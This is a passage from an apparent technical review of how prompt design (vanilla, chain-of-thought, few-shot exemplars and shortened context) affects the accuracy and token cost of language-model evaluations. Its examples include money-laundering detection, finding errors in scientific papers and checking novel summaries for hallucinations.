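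It isn't clear why Opus wrote so much. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's reasoning models think by default, but Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 thinks only if the request turns thinking on. Either the test setup turned it on, or the model wrote out its reasoning in the visible reply. Either way, the Opus baseline included reasoning that the Sonnet baseline did not.

For Sonnet, CoT produced 12 more correct answers, using about 18,600 extra output tokens per additional correct answer. For GPT-5.4, it produced 16 more, using about 3,400 extra tokens for each. With CoT, Opus used 104,222 extra tokens and got 8 fewer questions right.

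All of these changes could be sampling error. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 40 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 points for one score and almost 5 points for the difference between two independent scores. A difference needs to reach 9 or 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Every interval in the table includes zero, although the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely does.

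Because both prompts used the same questions, a sharper test would count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If 12 of Sonnet's answers improved and none got worse, the gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If 40 improved and 28 got worse, the net gain would still be 12, but chance could easily produce it. For the difference between prompts to be statistically significant, at most about 37 answers could have changed in either direction for Sonnet, and about 66 for GPT-5.4.

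The 200 questions come from only 21 simulated scenarios, so a model that misunderstands one scenario may miss several questions. When Zhang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios instead of single questions, the interval for Opus's direct accuracy became about a fifth wider.

The four models that wrote almost nothing in their direct runs gained about 4 points on average from CoT, while the three that had already written at length lost about 4. This would be expected if CoT helps mainly when the baseline contains no reasoning, but seven models and one set of questions are only weak evidence.

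The direct answers were also skewed toward particular letters. GPT-5.4 chose B for 109 of the 200 questions, although B was correct for only 47. Sonnet chose C 101 times, when it was correct for 48, and it got 69 percent of those 48 right but only 13 percent of the questions whose answer was B. Always choosing A would have scored 31.5 percent, more than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2 scored with direct answers. A model that can't work out an answer in a few tokens may default to one letter, and the equivalent in a yes-or-no detection task would be defaulting to "Yes" or "No".

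The benchmark is also an unfavorable test of CoT because its questions require numerical calculations that are hard to do in text. When the models could run the simulator, scores rose to about 84 percent for Opus and Sonnet and 72.5 percent for GPT-5.4. A small gain from CoT here doesn't imply a small gain on tasks that a model can solve by reasoning alone.

### When the default changes under the same prompt

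A provider can also change the baseline with a new model version. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but, Anthropic warns, with it on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet changed the same way between versions 4.6 and 5. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* guide adds that customers pay for the thinking as output even though their request hasn't changed.

If Opus 5 writes 500 hidden reasoning tokens before each of a thousand one-word replies, the output costs about $12.50 instead of 2.5 cents, at $25 per million tokens. Given the same vanilla prompt, Opus 4.8 answers without hidden reasoning and Opus 5 answers with it, so an evaluator comparing them might credit the whole improvement to the newer model even if some of it came from the reasoning.

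Evaluators can turn thinking off at most effort levels on Opus 5, but not on Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request to disable thinking now returns an error, as it does on Claude Fable 5.1, so neither model can be run with thinking off as a baseline. Opus 5.5 also has a lower default effort than Opus 5, so a request that omits the effort setting runs at lower effort on the newer model.

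According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 instead default to a reasoning effort of "none", and users who keep that setting should encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. This fits the chemistry results, where the two models wrote six tokens per question with the direct prompt and gained 7 or 8 points with CoT, though neither gain was clearly larger than chance. GPT-5.4 also has a separate verbosity setting, which controls the length of the visible reply and defaults to medium.

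To make a vanilla-prompt result comparable, an evaluator therefore has to record the prompt's wording, the model version, whether thinking was on, and how many output tokens the baseline used. Adding a direct-answer run also helps, because the difference between the two runs shows how much the model's default reply contributed to the result.

### How training sets the default length

Models of similar size can produce outputs of very different lengths, even when none is a reasoning model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that its small instruction-tuned Ministral models match or exceed the performance of comparable models while often producing about a tenth as many tokens.

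*Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on these models, compares them with Alibaba's Qwen 3 on GPQA Diamond and suggests why their outputs differ in length. Qwen 3's developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, first on reasoning problems and then on general tasks. Mistral skipped the reasoning stage for its instruct models, training them on example replies and then with a reward model that compared pairs of their own replies. The report calls this difference in training the likely reason, but Mistral didn't train a matched pair of models to isolate its effect.

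In a related experiment, Mistral added different amounts of long step-by-step reasoning to the example replies. Adding more raised scores on science and mathematics, but the chat model's replies also began to include long reflections, internal monologue and repeated checks of finished work. In a sample reply to a problem about number bases, the text repeatedly breaks off with "Wait" and checks the result another way before giving the answer. Mistral considered this unsuitable for a general chat model, so the shorter default gave up some accuracy on technical questions.

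The results in *Ministral 3* don't fully support the claim that the shorter replies match or exceed their competitors. On the MATH benchmark, the largest Ministral instruct model scored 90.4 percent and Qwen 3 14B, with thinking off, scored 87.0. Among smaller models the order reversed, with Qwen3-VL-8B scoring 94.6 percent and Ministral 3 8B scoring 87.6. An evaluator who gave all these models the same vanilla prompt would measure the developers' choices about length as well as the models' ability.

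### Longer replies to harder questions

The length of a vanilla reply also varies with the question. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, described an early form of this variation, which they called verbosity compensation. They told 14 models to reply as concisely as possible, using a single phrase if they could, and chose questions whose correct answers had at most three words. They counted any reply longer than three tokens as verbose.

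All the models produced verbose replies on all five datasets. The average share of verbose replies ranged from 13.6 percent for Llama 3 70B to 74.2 percent for Mistral 7B. Some replies repeated the question, and others listed several possible answers, added details or formatting, or were vague. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote "It is very large" instead of the correct answer, 3,029.

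Verbose replies were also less accurate. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, their recall was 27.6 points lower than concise replies'. Recall here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, so extra words can't lower it, and the scoring can't have caused the gap. Verbose replies also had higher uncertainty. The study measured this in open models by the probabilities they gave to their own words, and in closed models by how much repeated replies disagreed.

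The extra words may not have caused the errors. A hard question can make a model both less accurate and more verbose, and shortening the reply would then save tokens without fixing the answer. The study treated a verbose reply from a small model as a warning sign and had a larger model answer the question again. With Mistral 7B as the small model and GPT-4 as the larger one, this cut the share of verbose replies on Qasper from 63.8 to 16.2 percent.

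*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing replies of different lengths from the same model to the same instruction. Performance was still worse with longer replies on five of six tasks. But the model received information over several turns, and the suggested cause is that long early replies contain assumptions that confuse the model in later turns. That cause doesn't apply to a detection question with a single reply.

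*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning models also wrote longer replies to harder mathematics problems, and used more words such as "Wait" and "Perhaps". On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote "Perhaps" more than three times as often as one with 14 billion. These models write the extra text before the answer, and it can improve the answer, so a long reply may indicate a hard question without being worse.

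The average length of a vanilla reply depends on the test's mix of easy and hard items. A vanilla prompt may produce almost as few output tokens as a direct-answer prompt on a detection set of mostly obvious errors, but could produce several times as many on a set of borderline cases.

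## Few-shot examples and limited context

Adding few-shot examples lengthens the prompt, and limiting the context shortens it. Both changes mainly affect input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens, but they can also change the model's answer and the length of its reply.

### What exemplars show the model

Few-shot examples demonstrate a task, but they can change a score even if the model learns nothing about the task from them. They show the expected format, so a scoring program can parse more of the answers. Their labels suggest how common each answer is, and their length suggests how long a reply should be.

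One way to isolate the effect of format is to score the same replies by a lenient rule and a strict one. Naikar and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models*, did this with 1,200 questions about charts, which they gave to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as text tables. Their "accuracy" score accepted small differences in wording or rounding, while "exact match" required the expected string. The few-shot prompts had three exemplars of the same type as the question, such as arithmetic or yes-or-no. The simplest prompt asked for only the final answer, which makes it a direct-answer prompt. These are averages over the three models:

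| Prompt | Accuracy | Exact match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer | 69.8% | 60.7% | 9.1 |
| Few-shot | 72.3% | 64.7% | 7.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 72.2% | 61.4% | 10.8 |
| Few-shot CoT | 77.0% | 57.9% | 19.1 |

For GPT-4o, answer-only exemplars raised exact match from 59.1 to 68.5 percent but accuracy only from 69.8 to 70.3 percent. Nearly all of the gain in exact match came from writing answers in the expected form. GPT-4 gained 3.3 points of accuracy but lost 1.7 points of exact match, so exemplars don't always improve the format.

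The yes-or-no questions are the closest to detection. On these, few-shot CoT had the highest accuracy of the four prompts (76.3 percent, against 72.4 for the direct-answer prompt) but the lowest exact match (55.4 percent, against 62.8), so its rank depends on how strictly the answers are scored.

Few-shot CoT also produced long replies, 2.5 to 3 times the length of those to the direct-answer prompt. Answer-only exemplars lengthened replies by about 30 percent, and Naikar and Zhu consider them the most balanced choice.

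An instruction can also set the answer format, using far fewer tokens than exemplars do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks without exemplars. Where scoring required an exact match, they used the system prompt to get as many scorable replies as possible. One such instruction, "Respond only with a number", takes about five tokens, while an answer-only exemplar in the GSM8K tests by Sypherd and colleagues took about 65. But an instruction this strict rules out visible reasoning, so an evaluator who wants reasoning should instead ask for the answer on a separate last line.

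Sypherd and colleagues deliberately left out format instructions, partly so that few-shot prompts could benefit from showing the format. A one-line instruction might therefore have produced some of the gains they measured from examples.

In their results, worked exemplars produced shorter reasoning than zero-shot CoT in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This saved tokens but sometimes lowered accuracy. On MMLU, where the exemplars' reasoning was especially short, Llama's replies shrank from 342 to 182 tokens and its accuracy fell from 69.4 to 65.7 percent. The two Qwen models' replies shrank by a similar share without any loss of accuracy.

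Answer-only exemplars had a weaker effect on length. They shortened replies in seven of the nine combinations, but even then the average reply was between 130 and 226 tokens long. The exemplars' answers were only a few tokens long. Models trained to explain their answers often keep doing so after seeing several one-word answers, so an evaluator who needs short replies should ask for them explicitly.

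### How many exemplars are enough

Sypherd and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to eight on GSM8K. The table shows results averaged across their three models. Token counts include input and output.

| Exemplars | Answer-only: tokens | Answer-only: accuracy | Worked: tokens | Worked: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 | 81.0% | 283 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 338 | 81.9% | 346 | 83.7% |
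| 2 | 402 | 81.9% | 389 | 84.9% |
| 3 | 465 | 82.5% | 442 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 599 | 82.1% | 563 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 789 | 82.7% | 774 | 86.8% |

The first three worked examples added about 5.3 points, and the next five added only 0.6. Each point gained took 30.5 additional tokens with the first three examples and 553.8 with the next five. Answer-only examples were less efficient throughout, at 117.2 additional tokens per point for the first three and 1,621.5 after that.

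Going from three worked examples to eight changed Llama's accuracy by −0.1 points, Qwen 14B's by +0.1 and Qwen 32B's by +1.8, and each score has a standard error of about one point. For Llama and Qwen 14B, the five extra examples added more than 300 tokens per question with no measurable gain in accuracy.

Three exemplars may not be enough for every task. GSM8K questions are all broadly similar, so a few solutions can represent most of them, but a detector that has to recognize several kinds of error might need an exemplar of each. To find out how many are needed, the evaluator can add exemplars one at a time, measuring accuracy on a small labeled set, and stop when it levels off.

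### When exemplars lower the score

Answer-only exemplars raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations that Sypherd and colleagues tested. The clearest exception was Llama on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy fell from 51.1 to 35.4 percent with three exemplars.

The same exemplars had little effect on Qwen 14B, which went from 63.5 to 62.0 percent, but helped Qwen 32B, which went from 63.4 to 71.2 percent. They also shortened both Qwen models' replies by more than a quarter. Llama's replies stayed about the same length, at 226 tokens with exemplars and 221 without, so Llama does not seem to have copied the short format.

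BIG-Bench Hard accepts free-text answers, and the scoring program extracted them by matching fixed patterns, so it could have missed a correct answer in an unexpected place or wording. Sypherd and colleagues noticed some mistakes of this kind and warned that correct answers may have been marked incorrect. They used the same extraction method throughout, but a fixed rule can still miss more answers under one prompt than another.

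Broken replies, meaning empty or extremely long ones, explain at most part of the drop. They made up 8.6 percent of Llama's replies with the exemplars and 2.5 percent without. Even if every additional broken reply had replaced a correct answer, these replies would account for only about 6 of the 15.7 points lost. The rest must come from answers that the program misread or that were actually worse, and the published scores don't separate the two.

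The longer prompt probably didn't cause the drop, because Llama scored 70.5 percent with three worked examples, which made the prompt even longer. Those examples gave Llama reasoning to imitate as well as an answer format. An evaluator could look for the cause of such a drop by reading a sample of the replies marked wrong, or by rescoring them all with a more lenient rule, as Naikar and Zhu did.

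### Exemplars in a money-laundering test

In a detection task, the labels of the exemplars can matter as much as their format. A simple model of this uses odds:

odds of "Yes" = odds suggested by the exemplars × strength of the evidence

Suppose the evidence in a paragraph, taken alone, makes "Yes" 0.7 times as likely as "No", and the model multiplies these odds by the ratio of "Yes" to "No" exemplars. If half the exemplars are "Yes", the ratio is 1, the combined odds are 0.7, and the model answers "No". With eight "Yes" exemplars and four "No", the ratio is 2, the combined odds are 1.4, and the model answers "Yes". Language models don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how the choice of exemplars could raise both recall and the false positive rate.

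*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot and zero-shot prompts for detecting money laundering in synthetic bank transactions. Each prompt described a network of accounts and transfers around one transaction, and the model decided whether that transaction was illicit. The few-shot prompt added 12 examples, one for each of eight laundering patterns and four harmless ones. The main test set had 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 harmless ones.

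All seven models were reasoning models with downloadable weights. The table shows averages over five runs, with the zero-shot result first and the few-shot result second. The false positive rates follow from the reported precision and recall. The last column shows the model's average reasoning length per run.

| Model | Recall | FPR | No reply | Reasoning, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% → 79.2% | 100% → 81% | 0.2% → 11.7% | 2,179 → 4,147 |
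| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.8% → 96.4% | 100% → 94% | 0.2% → 2.1% | 1,147 → 1,998 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 99.9% → 95.4% | 100% → 95% | 0% → 2.0% | 1,485 → 2,810 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 99.0% → 82.4% | 98% → 81% | 0% → 2.0% | 2,930 → 6,458 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.9% → 54.5% | 90% → 57% | 11.9% → 38.5% | 12,647 → 14,764 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.8% → 84.9% | 98% → 82% | 0% → 0.9% | 15,566 → 22,208 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% → 98.3% | 99% → 95% | 0% → 1.0% | 10,456 → 11,578 |

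Most of the seven models flagged almost every transaction when the prompt had no exemplars. Adding exemplars reduced false alarms for all seven, but they also missed more laundering. Precision stayed between 31.6 and 34.1 percent under both prompts, close to the 33.3 percent that flagging every transaction would have given. The exemplars changed how often the models labeled transactions illicit without clearly improving their ability to distinguish the two classes.

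The exemplars helped the models name the laundering pattern. All seven models improved, by an average of 5.3 points, on a score that combines precision and recall across the patterns. The exemplars showed what each pattern looks like, which seems to have been more useful for naming a pattern than for deciding whether one was present.

The 12 exemplars also added about 30,000 input tokens per case, or roughly 113 million over the 3,753 cases. By comparison, GPT-OSS-120B used 106 million tokens, input and output together, for the whole zero-shot run. The exemplars lengthened every model's reasoning by between 11 and 120 percent, even though the explanations in them were brief. A reasoning model's hidden text doesn't necessarily follow the format of its exemplars.

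Some of the apparent fall in false alarms came from missing answers, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as "harmless". If a share m of requests fails, and failures are equally common among illicit and harmless cases, then:

measured recall = (1 − m) × recall among answered cases

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR among answered cases

Precision doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the missing replies. For Qwen3.5-27B, dividing recall by the share of requests that got a reply gives about 94 percent without few-shot examples and 89 percent with them. Most of the measured 28-point fall in recall would then be due to missing replies. Missing replies can't explain Nemotron Super's 17-point fall in recall, because only 2 percent of its replies were missing.

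Qwen3.5-27B lost so many replies because its requests exceeded the context limit. Nitarach and colleagues had set the limit at 131,072 tokens, half of what the model supports, because of memory constraints. The limit covered both the prompt and the space reserved for the reply. In one case, the prompt took 98,306 tokens and the request reserved another 32,767. The total of 131,073 was one token over the limit, so the server rejected the request before the model processed it. In the run Nitarach and colleagues examined, this error accounted for 1,443 of the model's 1,453 empty results.

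Missing replies can also be concentrated in a single run. GPT-OSS-120B gave no reply to 10.4 percent of few-shot requests in one run and to almost none in the other four. Its recall was 85 percent in that run, against an average of 96.4 percent over all five. An evaluator who had only that run might have blamed the exemplars for the low recall.

A more basic flaw limits what the test shows about exemplars. The prompts contained an unfilled placeholder instead of a transaction identifier, so they didn't specify which transaction the model should judge. Without that information, a model might reasonably flag any network that looks suspicious. Exemplars could have a different effect when the prompt specifies the transaction.

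A smaller test in the same work used different prompts with three commercial models, on 176 illicit cases and 22 harmless ones. One prompt had eight suspicious examples and four harmless ones, and another had only the eight suspicious ones. The counts below follow from the reported precision and recall, with results for the mixed prompt first.

| Model | Illicit cases flagged, of 176 | Harmless cases flagged, of 22 |
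|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 146 → 161 | 16 → 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 133 → 147 | 14 → 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 162 → 172 | 19 → 20 |

Without harmless exemplars, all three models flagged more suspicious cases and more harmless ones, as the odds model predicts. The exemplars' labels may not be the only cause, because the prompt with only suspicious exemplars also presented the case as already flagged and asked for the laundering pattern before the verdict. The false positive rates are imprecise because there were only 22 harmless cases.

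### When a shorter input helps

Cutting the context can remove material that distracts the model, but it can also remove the evidence. Let c be the share of real cases in which the shortened input still contains the evidence. If the model can't detect an error without the evidence, then:

recall with the cut = c × recall when the evidence is present

Suppose a model finds 40 percent of errors in full documents and 60 percent in excerpts that contain the error. Cutting the documents down to excerpts improves recall only if the excerpts contain the error more than two-thirds of the time. An excerpt can contain the error without the evidence needed to detect it, as in the Victoria example, so c must be the share of excerpts that contain both.

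Focused CoT suits questions whose relevant facts are easy to extract. It puts the important facts into a short, structured list, then has the model reason from the list alone. On arithmetic word problems, it cut Qwen3 14B's token use from 4,931 to 2,437, while Pass@5, the share of questions the model gets right at least once in five attempts, fell from 99.4 to 98.6 percent. These problems state their few relevant numbers outright, so the list is unlikely to leave anything out.

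Pass@5 can stay high even when single-attempt accuracy falls. If a model has a 70 percent chance of solving each question and its attempts are independent, its Pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent. An evaluator who runs a detector once per item also needs the single-attempt accuracy.

The money-laundering test shows how automatically limiting context can leave out the transaction under examination. To keep the prompts manageable, Nitarach and colleagues started from the sending account, followed transfers for two steps, and included at most 50 new neighbors for each account. The program had no rule to keep the transaction, which was missing from 324 of the 3,753 prompts in the main test set and 297 of the 2,268 in a second set. They have since released new prompts that always include and mark the transaction, but have not yet tested models on them.

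### Finding errors in scientific papers

Distraction and lost evidence both appear in SPOT, a benchmark from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025). It contains 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The models read whole papers, which averaged about 12,900 tokens of text and 18 images, and listed every error they found.

Son and colleagues also removed all the figures and retested the models on the 48 errors that a reader could detect from the text alone. All results are averages over eight runs.

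| Model | Precision, whole papers | Recall, all 91 errors | Recall, 48 text errors, with figures | Recall, 48 text errors, without figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 34.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
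| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the comparison between inputs is still informative. Removing the figures raised recall for eight of the ten models, which suggests that the images had distracted them. The two strongest models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse without the figures, probably because they had been using them to understand the text.

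The benefit for the other models is smaller than it looks, because Son and colleagues knew what the errors were and chose 48 that did not require a figure. Removing the figures therefore could not remove the evidence. An evaluator checking a new paper doesn't know in advance whether its errors require the figures. GPT-4.1 found about 5.5 of all 91 errors when it saw the figures. Without them, it found about 4 of the 48 text errors, and it could hardly have found duplicated images that it never saw, so it would probably have found fewer errors on the full set.

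The same problem would be more serious in a test that gave the model only the page with the error. Choosing that page requires knowing where the error is, which is much of what the detector is supposed to find. Such a test can show whether a model recognizes an error on a page it is given, but it can't measure false alarms on pages without errors because it includes none.

A real user would have to submit every page. Suppose a 12-page paper has one flawed page, and a model flags 60 percent of flawed pages and 10 percent of sound ones. Checking each page separately would produce, on average, 0.6 correct flags and 1.1 false alarms, for a precision of about 35 percent. The model would also write 12 replies instead of one, so it could use more output tokens even though each input is short.

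False alarms were already common when models were given whole papers. In each run, o3 made about 315 claims and found 19 of the 91 known errors, for a precision of 6.1 percent and a recall of 21.1 percent. The scoring counted any claim outside those 91 errors as false, which could have penalized correct claims. But when experts reviewed the claims that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made about two of the papers, they found only one real error that the benchmark had missed, a wrong unit.

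Some errors can't be found on a single page. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 18 were mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures, and 27 were reused or manipulated images. The model may need to see two distant parts of a paper to notice either kind.

A model with access to the whole paper can still connect those parts incorrectly. In one chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. But the optimal range was for the final mixture, while 0.2 M was the acid's concentration before mixing. An excerpt with only one of the numbers would have prevented this false alarm, but it would also have hidden the contradiction if it had been real.

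### Checking summaries against long novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests detection with much longer inputs. The model reads part of a novel and a summary of it, then scores how well the two agree. A low score marks the summary as containing a hallucination, a claim that the text doesn't support. Half of the 600 test summaries contain a hallucination.

The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound summaries that the model accepts. Always giving the same verdict scores 50 percent. These are the results with a prompt that asks for a score and an explanation:

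| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 54.7% | 51.7% |
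| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the models did worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not, so a long input doesn't always reduce accuracy. The individual declines are uncertain because there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths. For example, the 95 percent interval for Claude at 100,000 tokens runs from 58 to 76 percent.

The target summary length also rose from 900 words for the shortest texts to 1,500 for the longest, which gave the models more claims to check. The declines therefore don't show how much accuracy a model would gain from a shorter excerpt with the same summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help with the longest texts. It raised Claude's score from 67 to 75 percent but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67 to 61 percent.

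Llama scored zero because, with long inputs, it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given, and the benchmark counted all these missing answers as wrong. If the benchmark had counted them as "no hallucination", as the money-laundering test counted missing verdicts as "harmless", the same replies would have scored 50 percent. Evaluators should report the share of missing answers separately, since the scoring rule alone can change the result this much.

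*LongNovel* also tested a way to shorten the input without knowing where the hallucination was. A program split each summary into segments of about 75 characters, searched the novel for the most similar passages, and had the model compare each segment with those passages. The program accepted a summary only if every segment passed.

This had little effect on GPT-5.2-chat, which went from 81 to 83 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 74 to 75 percent at 100,000. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68 to 51 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 67 to 50 percent at 100,000, no better than always giving the same verdict.

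The likely reason is that errors accumulate. If a model wrongly rejects a sound segment with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a sound summary of n segments is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 20 segments, a false-alarm rate f of 1 percent per segment means that 18 percent of sound summaries are rejected, and a rate of 5 percent means that 64 percent are. The search can also return a passage that resembles the segment but lacks the earlier event that explains it, which raises f. Splitting the input therefore works well when the model rarely raises false alarms on short passages and each claim can be checked against a single passage.

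## Chain-of-thought prompts: where they help and how much text they need

A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt mainly changes a model's output, while few-shot examples and limited context mainly change its input. How much of the CoT text an evaluator can cut depends on why the text improves answers.

### Stored results or extra computation

One explanation is that the written steps store intermediate results, like "1901 minus 1837 is 64" in the Victoria example, for the model to use later. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call this the semantic-trace hypothesis.

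The other explanation is that extra tokens give the model extra computation, regardless of their content. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation per token. If it writes 70 tokens before its answer, it runs through its layers 70 more times, and each pass can use what earlier passes computed. If this "forward-pass-computation hypothesis" fully explained the benefit, irrelevant text would help as much as real reasoning of the same length.

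Earlier research gave the computation explanation some support. According to Wang and Reid, Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that longer reasoning in few-shot exemplars raised accuracy, and that even wrong reasoning could help if it was long enough. But the longer exemplars included extra steps, such as checking the answer, which may have shown the model a better method. In the same year, Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler could help with algorithmic tasks, but models needed intensive training to use it.

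### A test with filler text

Wang and Reid compared filler with real reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a model rewrite the correct solution to each problem at several lengths, including about 19, 139 and 285 words. They removed the final step, gave six open-weight models the question and the remaining reasoning, and had each model complete the phrase "The answer is". For the filler version, they padded the 19-word reasoning to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text.

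| Model | 119 words with filler vs. 19 words of reasoning | 139 words of reasoning vs. 119 words with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

A hundred words of filler made no clear difference or slightly lowered accuracy for five of the six models. Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points, more than chance would explain, so extra computation may have helped it a little. But it gained five times as much when real reasoning replaced the filler.

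The first few words of reasoning had the largest effect. Compared with a direct answer, 19 words of reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points. Extending the reasoning to 285 words added 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had scored 48 percent with 19 words, but only 2 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored 97 percent.

Errors in the reasoning made models less accurate, which suggests that they use its content. Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the flawed reasoning left models close to guessing, 9 to 34 points below their direct-answer scores. A detector that reasons badly could therefore do worse than one that answers directly.

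These models read reasoning they hadn't written, most of it from a correct solution. The experiment shows that content matters, but an ordinary CoT prompt might produce larger or smaller gains.

### Longer and shorter replies with the same plan

Wang and Reid also ran a test using only text the models had written themselves. They asked 25 models the same questions many times. From each model's replies to a question, they paired a shorter reply with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers in the replies hidden.

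Models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, so length itself can appear to cause errors unless the replies being compared have matching plans. Without matching, longer replies from Qwen3-4B were less accurate, but the difference almost disappeared once the plans matched.

On the MATH-500 problems, the longer replies changed accuracy by these amounts:

| Models | Change in accuracy | 95 percent interval |
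|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Five non-reasoning models | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Most models gained nothing from using at least 50 percent more tokens. Some non-reasoning models did benefit on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points and the smallest Qwen3 model gained 4.6. The MATH-500 result for non-reasoning models is less certain than it looks, because their longer replies scored 2.4 points lower when Claude Opus 4.8 judged which plans matched.

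Wang and Reid had a model label the extra text without knowing which replies were correct. Checking steps were more common when the longer reply beat the shorter one than when it lost, both for the DeepSeek models and for the other reasoning models. Restating and elaborating were no more common. In the Victoria example, repeating that she was a British queen would be elaboration, while adding 73 to 1837 to get 1910, nine years after her death, would be a check. An evaluator who wants a detector to use more tokens should probably ask for a check rather than more detail.

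Wang and Reid also detected no loss of accuracy when they cut models' reasoning from about 300 words to about 27 without removing any steps, although a test of 300 questions could miss a loss of a few points.

In a further experiment, rewriting the same steps in fuller prose still changed accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 points and more often upward than downward. A terse list such as "6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9" leaves out what the numbers stand for, and fuller prose may help a model keep track of them. On StrategyQA, however, two of the four models tested scored about 4 points lower with the longest version of the supplied reasoning than with the shortest.

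These results complicate the evidence that too much reasoning lowers accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, and peaked at shorter lengths for more capable models. Part of any such fall could occur because models write more when an attempt is already going wrong.

### Why mathematics and logic gain most

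If written steps help mainly by storing intermediate results, CoT should help most on tasks that produce many of them. *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) tested where the gains occur, first by collecting published results. Of 4,642 papers from three conferences, 110 compared CoT with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in total.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

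The paper then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but CoT made almost no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. Across 13 datasets that mainly tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Twenty-six of those gains came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which both include mathematics questions.

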